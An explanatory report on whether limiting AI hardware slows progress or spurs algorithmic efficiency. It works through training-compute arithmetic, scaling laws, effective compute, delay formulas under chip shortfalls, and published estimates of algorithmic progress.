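# Compute scarcity as a lever for AI governance: does limiting hardware slow progress or push developers toward efficiency?

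## Chips, training and algorithmic efficiency: the basic ideas

Computing power, or compute, is one of the three technical inputs to artificial intelligence, alongside data and algorithms. Developers buy or rent it as specialised chips, which fill data centres by the tens of thousands. Governments that want to influence who builds advanced AI, or how fast, often try to control compute before data or algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical goods that inspectors can find and count, sellers can withhold, and only a few companies can make. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and some proposals would go further and cap the compute that any developer may use.

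Researchers disagree about whether limits on hardware slow AI down. Supporters say they delay progress. Critics say that better algorithms make up for the missing hardware, and that a chip shortage speeds the search for them. The critics' argument combines three claims: that efficiency improves regardless of chip supply, that good methods on few chips can match ordinary methods on many, and that scarcity causes efficiency gains that would not otherwise have happened. Each claim needs its own evidence, because training methods could improve every year without a chip shortage contributing to the improvement.

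Suppose a developer planned to train its next model on 10,000 chips but gets only 1,000. It can train a smaller model, train for longer, take chips from its other work, or find a method that needs less compute. Working out how much each option recovers takes some arithmetic.

### Counting the operations

The usual measure of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. (FLOP/s, with the added "per second", measures the speed of a chip.) A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the standard estimate. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to correct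 the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, so 4 more. With N parameters and D tokens, training compute is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the figures needed to make this estimate for a recent model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token uses only a fraction of the model, here 49 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large database of AI models, advises in *Estimation* counting only the active parameters in such cases. The estimate is therefore 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters would make it about 33 times too large. The true total is higher than the estimate because the rule leaves out some of the computation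 needed to handle long texts, and the token count covers only the main phase of training.

The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of the peak. At 40%, a run of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 28 days on 10,000 H100s, or about 280 days on 1,000. The H100 is only a unit of comparison here, not a description of DeepSeek's own hardware. A developer with a tenth of the chips could therefore complete a run of this size by waiting, but barely, since Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense. A developer whose run already takes three months on a full supply of chips can't stretch it tenfold.

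### What a tenth of the compute costs in performance

If the developer doesn't wait, it trains with less compute, and researchers can predict fairly well how much worse the model will be. Training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, a regularity now known as a scaling law. In their fit, with model size and data well chosen, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, while losing nine tenths of the compute raises it by about 12%.

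This pattern is called diminishing returns to scale. Later versions of the law add a floor, L = L∞ + k/C^α, where L∞ is the loss that remains however much compute one adds. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that slopes differ between experimental settings and treats the law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

Users care about what a model can do, which a 12 per cent change in loss doesn't directly measure. Epoch AI fits scores on individual tests to S-shaped curves in compute. On such a curve, the same cut in compute barely lowers a score that is already near the top, but greatly lowers one that is still climbing. Scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict which abilities a smaller model will lack.

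Scaling laws also show how to divide a smaller compute budget between model size and training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates this as a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter when the only aim is the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Since compute depends on parameters multiplied by tokens, a developer with a tenth of the compute would train a model about a third as large on about a third as much text.

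### Getting more from the same compute

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested their rule against Gopher, an earlier model from the company with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. They trained their own model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget but used 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests because they had divided the budget better between parameters and tokens. This was a gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute.

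Researchers measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain score and the new one needs 2.5 × 10²⁴, the gain is 4. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes a way to estimate the gain from published results. If a small model with the improvement outperforms a larger model without it, the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is a lower bound on the gain.

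Effective compute combines the two quantities:

E = A × C,

where C is physical compute and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, in which A equals 1. Applied to the developer that lost nine tenths of its chips, with round numbers:

| Case | Physical compute C (FLOP) | Efficiency A | Effective compute E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 10²⁶ | 1 | 10²⁶ |
| A tenth of the chips, same methods | 10²⁵ | 1 | 10²⁵ |
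| A tenth of the chips, methods four times better | 10²⁵ | 4 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Unrestricted rival with the same better methods | 10²⁶ | 4 | 4 × 10²⁶ |

The restricted developer needs A to reach 10 to get back to its original plan. But if its rival learns the same methods, it stays ten times behind however large A becomes. The value of an efficiency gain therefore depends on whether the goal is to reach a fixed level of capability or to keep up with the rival.

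The formula is convenient but a little too simple. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from a new method as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f is the same at every scale, a single A is enough. But some improvements help more at large scale than at small, so a well-supplied laboratory would measure a different A from a laboratory with a tenth of the chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which uses effective compute throughout, cautions that compute and algorithms complement each other, so the formula can't be expected to hold if only one of them increases by many orders of magnitude.

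Real cases are also harder to interpret than Chinchilla. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a newer DeepSeek base model is comparable to the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding. The newer model uses at most 16 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives roughly 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of the earlier figure. That looks like a compute-equivalent gain of slightly more than 2. But the comparison is DeepSeek's own, and the company partly credits better training data, which may have taken a good deal of compute to collect or generate.

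### Algorithms, chips and money

AI gets cheaper through improvements in both hardware and algorithms, and the term "efficiency" often blurs the two. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates hardware price-performance (FLOP per dollar) from algorithmic efficiency (performance per FLOP). Hardware price-performance multiplied by the budget gives C, while A covers only algorithmic efficiency.

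The recent growth of C has come more from higher spending than from better chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) reports that the cost of training is rising 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. The product is 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth it reports in training compute for frontier language models, the most capable ones, though the periods behind these rates don't match exactly. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth. A rich developer under export controls may therefore have the money but be unable to buy operations at the usual price.

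Better use of existing chips does not fit neatly into these categories. If engineers raise utilisation from 30% to 40% of peak, they get a third more operations from the same hardware, which is an efficiency gain per chip but not per FLOP. This helps a developer short of chips as much as a better algorithm would, so anyone making a claim about efficiency under scarcity should specify whether they are measuring it per chip or per FLOP.

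### Where the compute goes

So far the developer has used its chips for one training run, but in practice that run accounts for a small part of spending on compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of the runs that produced their released models. These final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies, over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation and unreleased models. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of computing operations than of spending, because they tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do.

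Reinforcement learning also uses computing power. After the main training, the model attempts tasks, and further training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Most of the work is generating attempts, which uses chips less fully than ordinary training does. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to V4 separately for mathematics, coding and other fields, then merged the resulting specialist models into one.

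Serving users also takes compute. A model performs about 2 operations per active parameter for each token, and OpenAI serves around a billion people. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users.

If half the compute goes to R&D, and a tenth of that to final runs, final runs take about 5% of the total. A developer that lost nine-tenths of its chips could, on paper, still do its final runs in full, but it would have only another 5% for everything else, which used to take 95%. This estimate mixes figures from two years and relies on yearly averages, although a big run needs its chips all at once. Still, it suggests that a hardware limit may first reduce experiments and service to customers, and may shrink the flagship model last.

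The compute used in a final training run is a poor measure of a developer's total R&D compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, in a year when the company's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

### Kinds of hardware limit

The policies under discussion restrict different things:

- Export controls bar companies from selling advanced chips to certain countries. They can also cover chipmaking tools, so that those countries can't easily produce substitutes.
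- Limits on remote access deal with renting. A company can use chips in a foreign data centre over the internet without importing any.
- A cap on training operations sets a maximum number of FLOP for a single run. It differs from a reporting threshold, which obliges a developer to notify the authorities of a large run but lets the run go ahead.
- A cap on hardware held limits the chips, or the total FLOP/s, that one developer may control.
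- Limits on chip production restrict how many AI chips factories turn out, which tightens supply for everybody.

Some designs would build the limit into the hardware. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues discuss chips that could form fast connections with only a small number of others, which would hamper very large training runs without affecting smaller jobs. No such chips existed when they wrote.

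A cap on operations per run restricts only the runs that would exceed it, so a developer could still use 10,000 chips for small experiments and for serving paying users. Limits on chip access, holdings or production reduce the computing power available for all uses, and the developer decides which uses to cut.

### How fast the frontier is moving

A developer with a fixed supply of chips falls behind as frontier developers use more compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months; an earlier Epoch AI summary gives a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. At the central rate, a developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute can train at the scale the frontier used about 17 months earlier. The delay in capability could be shorter or longer than this lag in compute, depending on how A changes.

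The growth may not last. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is rising only 2.5-fold a year, so the largest training runs have been growing faster than the supply of new chips. Epoch AI notes that the leading laboratories could do this because others held much of the world's AI compute, and that once the laboratories hold a much larger share, their growth will depend more directly on chip production.

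Training compute is poorly documented for the newest models. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but many developers disclose no such figure. In mid-2026, the largest run for which Epoch AI had a figure was xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Figures for newer models are mostly extrapolated. When Epoch AI has to guess a run's length and hardware, as it did for GPT-4, it labels the estimate speculative and allows for an error of up to 31-fold in either direction, which is larger than the tenfold cut in the example.

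## The argument that limiting hardware buys time

Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, make a detailed case for governing AI through its hardware. They discuss much more than restrictions, including subsidised computing for academics and reporting rules for large training runs, and they say that they differ among themselves about which measures would be desirable. The argument for restriction runs through several parts of their paper and has four premises:

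1. More compute produces more capable AI.
2. Governments can control compute, because chips are easy to detect, withhold and count, and very few companies can make them.
3. Developers without enough chips can't fully replace them with something else.
4. The resulting delay is worth what it costs.

The dispute about efficiency is mostly about whether developers can make up for missing chips. But limiting hardware gains useful time only if the argument's other premises also hold, and some of them have much better support than others.

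### The support for each premise

Training compute for notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, mostly because developers paid for ever larger clusters. Sastry and colleagues take this as evidence that compute drives capability, since companies would hardly have spent so much without getting better models. They also note that the first groups to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had relatively large amounts of compute or large grants from someone who did. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute correlates with a model's risks as well as its capabilities, and that it is currently the best measure for identifying the general-purpose models that regulators should examine.

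The correlation has exceptions. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, outperformed humans at its task with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 required. The premise is most reliable for general-purpose models at the frontier.

The claim that governments can control compute rests on physical facts. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a supercomputer announced by Amazon's cloud division, with 20,000 Nvidia H100s, would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. A facility like that is hard to hide, although an operator could conceivably put one underground, and a satellite image can't show whether a data centre is training AI or hosting websites. Whoever holds a chip can also deny others access to it, and while one developer is using it, nobody else can. Algorithms are much harder to withhold. The US government tried to restrict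 access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Supply is also very concentrated. When the paper appeared, one Dutch company, ASML, made all the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactured most of those chips, and Nvidia designed more than 90% of the graphics processors in data centres. AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, so a control could in principle avoid affecting ordinary computing. According to the paper, the concentration of supply could change, partly because of the controls themselves, since a country that loses access to foreign chips has a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, though doing so would probably be very hard.

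The paper gives less support to the claim that developers can't replace the missing chips. It lists several ways around a control: smuggling, chips that fall just outside the rules, rented computing in another country, and larger numbers of weaker chips. Better algorithms are another. In *AI and Compute* (2022), CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, forecast that growth in compute would soon have to slow and judged that better hardware designs and algorithms were unlikely to make up fully for the slowdown. That judgment hasn't been tested, because the slowdown didn't come and frontier training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year.

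Sastry and colleagues concede that scrutiny of large training runs could encourage work on algorithmic breakthroughs. They add that the incentive for this work is already very strong, because every developer gains from using its chips better. If they are right, a chip shortage would strengthen that incentive only a little. However, they infer this from developers' incentives and have no measurements to support it.

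They report several reasons people have given for slowing AI down. Leading developers may be unable to protect their models from thieves, safety work may lag behind capabilities work, and society may not be ready. They also call the opportunity costs of slowing down extremely high, and note that a company or country that slows down alone may simply fall behind others that don't.

### What the authors concede about efficiency

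According to Sastry and colleagues, compute governance works best when a given capability takes a lot of compute, compute is expensive, and using a lot of it takes a large data centre. All of these conditions are weakening as algorithms and chips improve, and developers may also learn to split a training run across several smaller sites. Sastry and colleagues expect hardware and software progress to make many controls less effective over time.

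How much this matters, they argue, depends on whether a government cares about absolute or relative capability. The compute needed to match GPT-4 falls every year, but the compute needed to train the world's best model keeps rising. A regulator that watches only the largest clusters can therefore keep track of frontier developers as long as larger runs give better models, but it will lose track of the growing number of developers who can match last year's best models. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) makes the same argument for a general readership, and says that efficiency makes compute harder to govern by eroding its detectability and excludability.

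So proponents expect hardware limits to delay progress rather than block it permanently. Whether the delay counts as a success depends on what the limits were meant to slow.

### Three meanings of "buying time"

Some people want the most capable models to arrive later. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, describes this aim as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. Limiting yearly chip production would serve this aim. Sastry and colleagues also describe a compute reserve, in which governments would buy most or all of the best AI chips at market prices and release them to the market at a chosen rate. Slowing the frontier requires limiting the leading developers, who build the most capable models.

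Others want a particular rival to stay behind. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to China to limit Chinese access to leading AI, a goal that would be met if a gap remained between the two countries, however fast the frontier moved. But Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there has been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about the goal of the export controls.

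A third aim is to delay the spread of a particular dangerous capability. Suppose a frontier model can help its user break into power grids. Its developer may guard it well, but others will eventually train a model that can do the same. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time until many less well-resourced groups can do so a "critical period". They think governments may sometimes reasonably try to extend it by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute. Helen Toner calls a similar interval an "adaptation buffer", which the page for her interview on the *Cognitive Revolution* podcast describes as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability.

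A limit can achieve one of these aims and fail at another. Export controls on one country do not slow developers elsewhere. A cap on every training run holds back the leader and lets its rivals catch up. The size of these effects depends on how fast efficiency improves.

### How long a shortage of chips lasts

Take a developer that planned to train with compute C but can get only C/k, where k is the size of the shortfall. Set today's algorithmic efficiency at 1 and let it grow by a factor a each year. After t years the developer has effective compute of aᵗ × C/k. It reaches the level it originally planned when aᵗ = k, so the delay is

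t = ln k / ln a.

Estimates of a vary a great deal. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range from 3 to 60 for the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. The delays, in years, are:

| Shortfall in compute | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 100-fold | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

An example in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* agrees with the first column. At threefold yearly progress, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range for *a* that starts lower, at 2, and at that rate the tenfold shortfall would last 3.3 years.

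Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the shortfall, making a control ten times tighter adds a fixed number of years instead of multiplying the delay. For the same reason, leaks shorten the delay less than one might expect. If a developer has a hundredth of the compute it wants and smugglers double its supply, the delay at threefold annual progress falls from 4.2 years to 3.6.

These figures measure how long a developer takes to reach the level it had planned for today, not how far it is behind a rival that is also improving. If compute grows fivefold a year for both developers and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute is then ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years behind, or about ten months. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which it describes as conservative. At that rate,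 a tenfold gap is a lag of exactly one year. A tenfold shortage can therefore mean a delay of two years or less than one, depending on whether the restricted developer's supply stays fixed or grows along with everyone else's.

The same method works for a freeze on everyone's compute. If compute normally grows by a factor g a year, a normal year multiplies effective compute by g × a. With hardware frozen, efficiency has to supply all of this growth, which takes

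t = ln(g × a) / ln a

years. With g = 5 and a = 3, one year of progress stretches to about 2.5 years. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, it stretches to only 1.9. A milder limit that halves the growth of compute, from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, turns twelve months of progress into about sixteen. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from a Washington think tank, projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s frontier models would use about 1,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and about a million times the effective compute. That gives algorithms a factor of 1,000 as well, so algorithms alone would take about twice as long to reach the million.

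All of this assumes that efficiency improves at the same pace however much hardware developers have. Some forecasts instead tie progress closely to compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that efficiency will keep its past ratio to compute, so that every tenfold increase in physical compute comes with a 5.4-fold gain in efficiency. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) similarly assumes that the length of the tasks models can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. If either rule still held when compute stopped growing, a freeze would stop progress entirely, whereas under the earlier assumption a year's progress would take 2.5 years. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives some support to the assumption that efficiency is independent of compute, since its analysis suggests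 that only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The assumption could also fail in the other direction. If scarcity makes developers more inventive, a rises for those short of chips, and the delay shrinks. If a rose from 3 to 4, a tenfold shortfall would cause a delay of 1.7 years instead of 2.1.

### The access effect and the performance effect

An efficiency gain usually reaches more than one developer. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) distinguish two effects that the same improvement in methods produces. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget, including the largest, buys better performance each year.

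The longer version of their paper, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), counts cheaper chips as well as better algorithms, since both raise the performance that a given investment buys. Together, these cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of about 3.8 each year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Export controls can block part of this fall in price by keeping the newest and cheapest chips from restricted developers, but they don't block published algorithms.

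To see how the two effects act on a gap between developers, suppose one trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and another with 10²⁵. Their compute stays constant, and both use the same methods, which become three times as efficient each year. If a dangerous capability takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, the larger developer reaches it after one year and the smaller one after 3.1 years. By then the larger developer has ten times the effective compute that the capability requires, and may have found a more dangerous one. Under these assumptions, the smaller developer reaches every capability 2.1 years after the larger one.

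Now add hardware limits of different kinds:

| Limit | Larger developer reaches X | Smaller developer reaches X | Interval between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 1.0 | Year 3.1 | 2.1 years |
| Smaller developer loses nine tenths of its compute | Year 1.0 | Year 5.2 | 4.2 years |
| Both lose half their compute | Year 1.6 | Year 3.7 | 2.1 years |
| Nobody may use more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a run | Year 2.5 | Year 3.1 | 0.6 years |

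Taking compute from the smaller developer, as an export control would, doubles the gap between the two developers without delaying the frontier. Halving everyone's compute delays both developers by about seven months and leaves the gap unchanged. The cap on training runs delays the first appearance of X by a year and a half but does not delay the smaller developer, which was already below the cap. If defenders begin to prepare only when they see X, the cap cuts their preparation time from about two years to a little over seven months, but they lose nothing if they use the extra year and a half before X appears.

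Hardware limits look less effective at preventing a capability from spreading over a longer period, because more developers can obtain enough chips as the number required falls. A capability that takes 10,000 chips today would take one chip after 8.4 years if efficiency improved threefold a year, or after a little over two years if it improved sixtyfold a year. *The Closing Window* warns that compute governance would likely become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

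### When the gap persists and when it closes

The gap in this example stays tenfold because Pilz and colleagues explicitly make simplifying assumptions: constant investment, equal access to new methods, and no access to anyone else's models. Relaxing the first two tends to widen the gap. The largest companies have increased their spending much faster than others, employ many of the best researchers, and increasingly keep their methods secret. If the smaller developer's efficiency grew twofold a year while the larger one's grew threefold, the tenfold gap would widen to about 34-fold after three years.

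A developer short of chips could in theory catch up with a better-supplied rival by improving its efficiency faster. But if scarcity raised its yearly improvement from threefold to fourfold, while the rival continued at threefold and learned none of its new methods, the developer would still need eight years to make up a tenfold disadvantage in effective compute. Catching up would take longer if the developer published its methods or its researchers moved to the rival.

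A performance ceiling can close the gap between developers on its own. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and more compute has added little since. If the usefulness of AI for some task stops growing at 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, the larger developer in the example reaches that level in year 2 and the smaller one in year 4.1, after which they are equally good at the task. Diminishing returns have a similar but weaker effect. Pilz and colleagues note that most AI applications still seem far from a technical ceiling, but a practical one can come much sooner. For example, a voice assistant that only has to recognise twenty commands gains nothing from a larger vocabulary.

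Copying can remove the delay altogether. If the larger developer publishes its model's parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, the smaller one has capability X the same day, regardless of its chips. A developer that steals the parameters gets the same result. Developers can also use distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of a more capable one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes distillation and the reuse of existing models as ways to get comparable capabilities with substantially less compute. It notes that fine-tuning, which briefly trains a finished model further, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. The delay formula covers none of these routes because it assumes that every developer starts from scratch.

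Hardware limits still have some effect after a model leaks, because a copied model needs chips to run. One copy needs relatively few, but serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies at once as researchers or hackers, takes many. The limits mainly restrict how widely a developer subject to them can use the copied model.

### A lead in compute and a lead in defence

A lead is worth having partly because the leader can use it to protect everyone else. A company with a better model might find and repair software weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and add that even near a performance ceiling, the leader could run more copies of its defensive systems than an attacker could run of its offensive ones.

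But this depends on the kind of harm. Even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model. Once the weaker model is good enough to do the damage, it makes little difference whether the leader is ten or a hundred times ahead. In other fields, such as financial trading, a small lead matters a lot because a slightly faster system can take most of the profit. A tenfold advantage in compute can therefore be nearly worthless or decisive, and the delay formula doesn't account for this difference.

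Some harms also need little compute. The original AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used, and similar tools could help design a pathogen. Safeguards are cheap to remove, too. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose parameters were public, with $200 and a single graphics processor, so no plausible limit on large clusters would have stopped them.

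The leader is also likely to encounter new dangers first, and controls that hold back only its rivals do nothing about an accident in its own laboratory. If the leader stops because it finds a model too dangerous, the access effect continues. In the example, the smaller developer reaches the same point 2.1 years later. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* concludes that a pause by the leading companies probably works only while few others have the capability. A long pause could require global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and even then it might not fully succeed.

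Critics also question whether the delay justifies the effort of enforcing it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points to nuclear nonproliferation, which has taken decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. That effort was at least somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues use the same comparison to support controlling chips, while acknowledging that it is imperfect. The comparison is weakened by the threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance, since the uranium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink at that rate.

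In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that dangerous capabilities will spread. She thinks making good use of the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability becomes widely available, is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to prevent the spread. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling who has a capability becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and also blocks beneficial uses. They want societies to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread. For biological weapons, this could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment, which would help no matter how many chips it took to train the attacker's model.

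## How fast AI training has become more efficient

Published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows vary widely. *The Closing Window* gives a range of 3- to 60-fold a year. Some of the spread is statistical uncertainty, but much of it arises because researchers measure different things and call them all algorithmic progress.

### From image recognition to language models

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, tracked how much compute it took to train a neural network to the accuracy of AlexNet, the best image-recognition program of 2012. They retrained popular later designs from scratch, counted the operations each one needed to reach that accuracy, and recorded which needed the fewest at each date. By 2019 the compute required had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical rate at which chips improved,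 would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

A halving time of T months corresponds to a yearly factor of

a = 2^(12/T),

so 16 months means about 1.7-fold a year. Somebody actually ran these programs, which makes the result easy to trust, but it depends heavily on the starting point. If AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 passes through the images, Hernandez and Brown calculate, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

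Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model based on scaling laws to image classifiers. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months, which means it falls about 2.5-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4 to 25 months, or from 8-fold to 1.4-fold a year. They also estimated how much algorithms and compute each contributed to better accuracy, using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. The two contributed about equally. *From AGI to ASI* cites both vision studies for a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed, which is faster than the central estimate of either.

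For language models the standard reference is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, training data and loss on a few standard collections of text. They then took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let both parameters and data become more valuable each year:

L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β,

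N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t), D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t).

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and t the years since a base year. If g_N is 0.5, for example, a model of a given size performs as well as one about 1.65 times as large did a year earlier. Since training compute is roughly 6ND, effective compute grows at a rate of g_N + g_D, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years. The formula omits the minimum loss that scaling laws usually include, because the data were insufficient to estimate it reliably. Ho and colleagues report that adding it back made no practical difference to the result.

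Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. They tried about 90 versions of their statistical model. Pooling the ten that predicted best barely changed the central estimate, to 7.8 months, but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. The data therefore rule out stagnation much more firmly than very fast progress, since a halving every 1.5 months would be a 256-fold gain per year.

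Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from better methods. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so on a logarithmic scale it accounted for slightly under two thirds of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues are wary of the 22,000-fold figure because no model in their data matches another with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. They also see no compelling evidence that a developer could match a much larger model by applying every modern method to an extremely small one, which is what a developer with very few chips would need to do.

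Some of the progress came in large steps that the smooth curve doesn't show. The transformer alone, the design behind nearly all current language models, improved efficiency by a factor of about 7 (with an interval from 3 to 46), equal to nearly two years of progress at the average pace. A developer waiting for better methods to make up for a shortage of chips might get such a step early, late or not at all.

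### Separating methods from scale

Developers made their models larger in the same years they improved their methods, so a regression can't cleanly separate the two effects. Ho and colleagues (2024) list this among the limits of their study. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports Parker Whitfill's 2025 argument that correcting for this bias may cut the estimated progress about tenfold.

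If the tenfold difference refers to the cumulative gain, as the context suggests, the yearly rate changes much less. A 22,000-fold gain over nine years is 3.0-fold a year, and a 2,200-fold gain is still about 2.4-fold a year. At the lower rate, efficiency gains would make up for a tenfold shortfall in chips in 2.7 years instead of 2.1.

One way around the problem is to measure the effect of compute among models whose methods are the same. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with test scores instead of loss. Most tests become too easy within a year or two, so no single test covers a long period. They therefore combined 38 tests and 179 models into one scale, on which a model's expected score on a test depends on the difference between its capability and the test's difficulty. Capability on this scale rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm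 of training compute F:

capability = k × ln F + b.

Here k is the return to more compute, and b rises when methods improve. They estimated k within three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, they could work out b for every model, and among the most capable models of each date it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of

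e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

each year.

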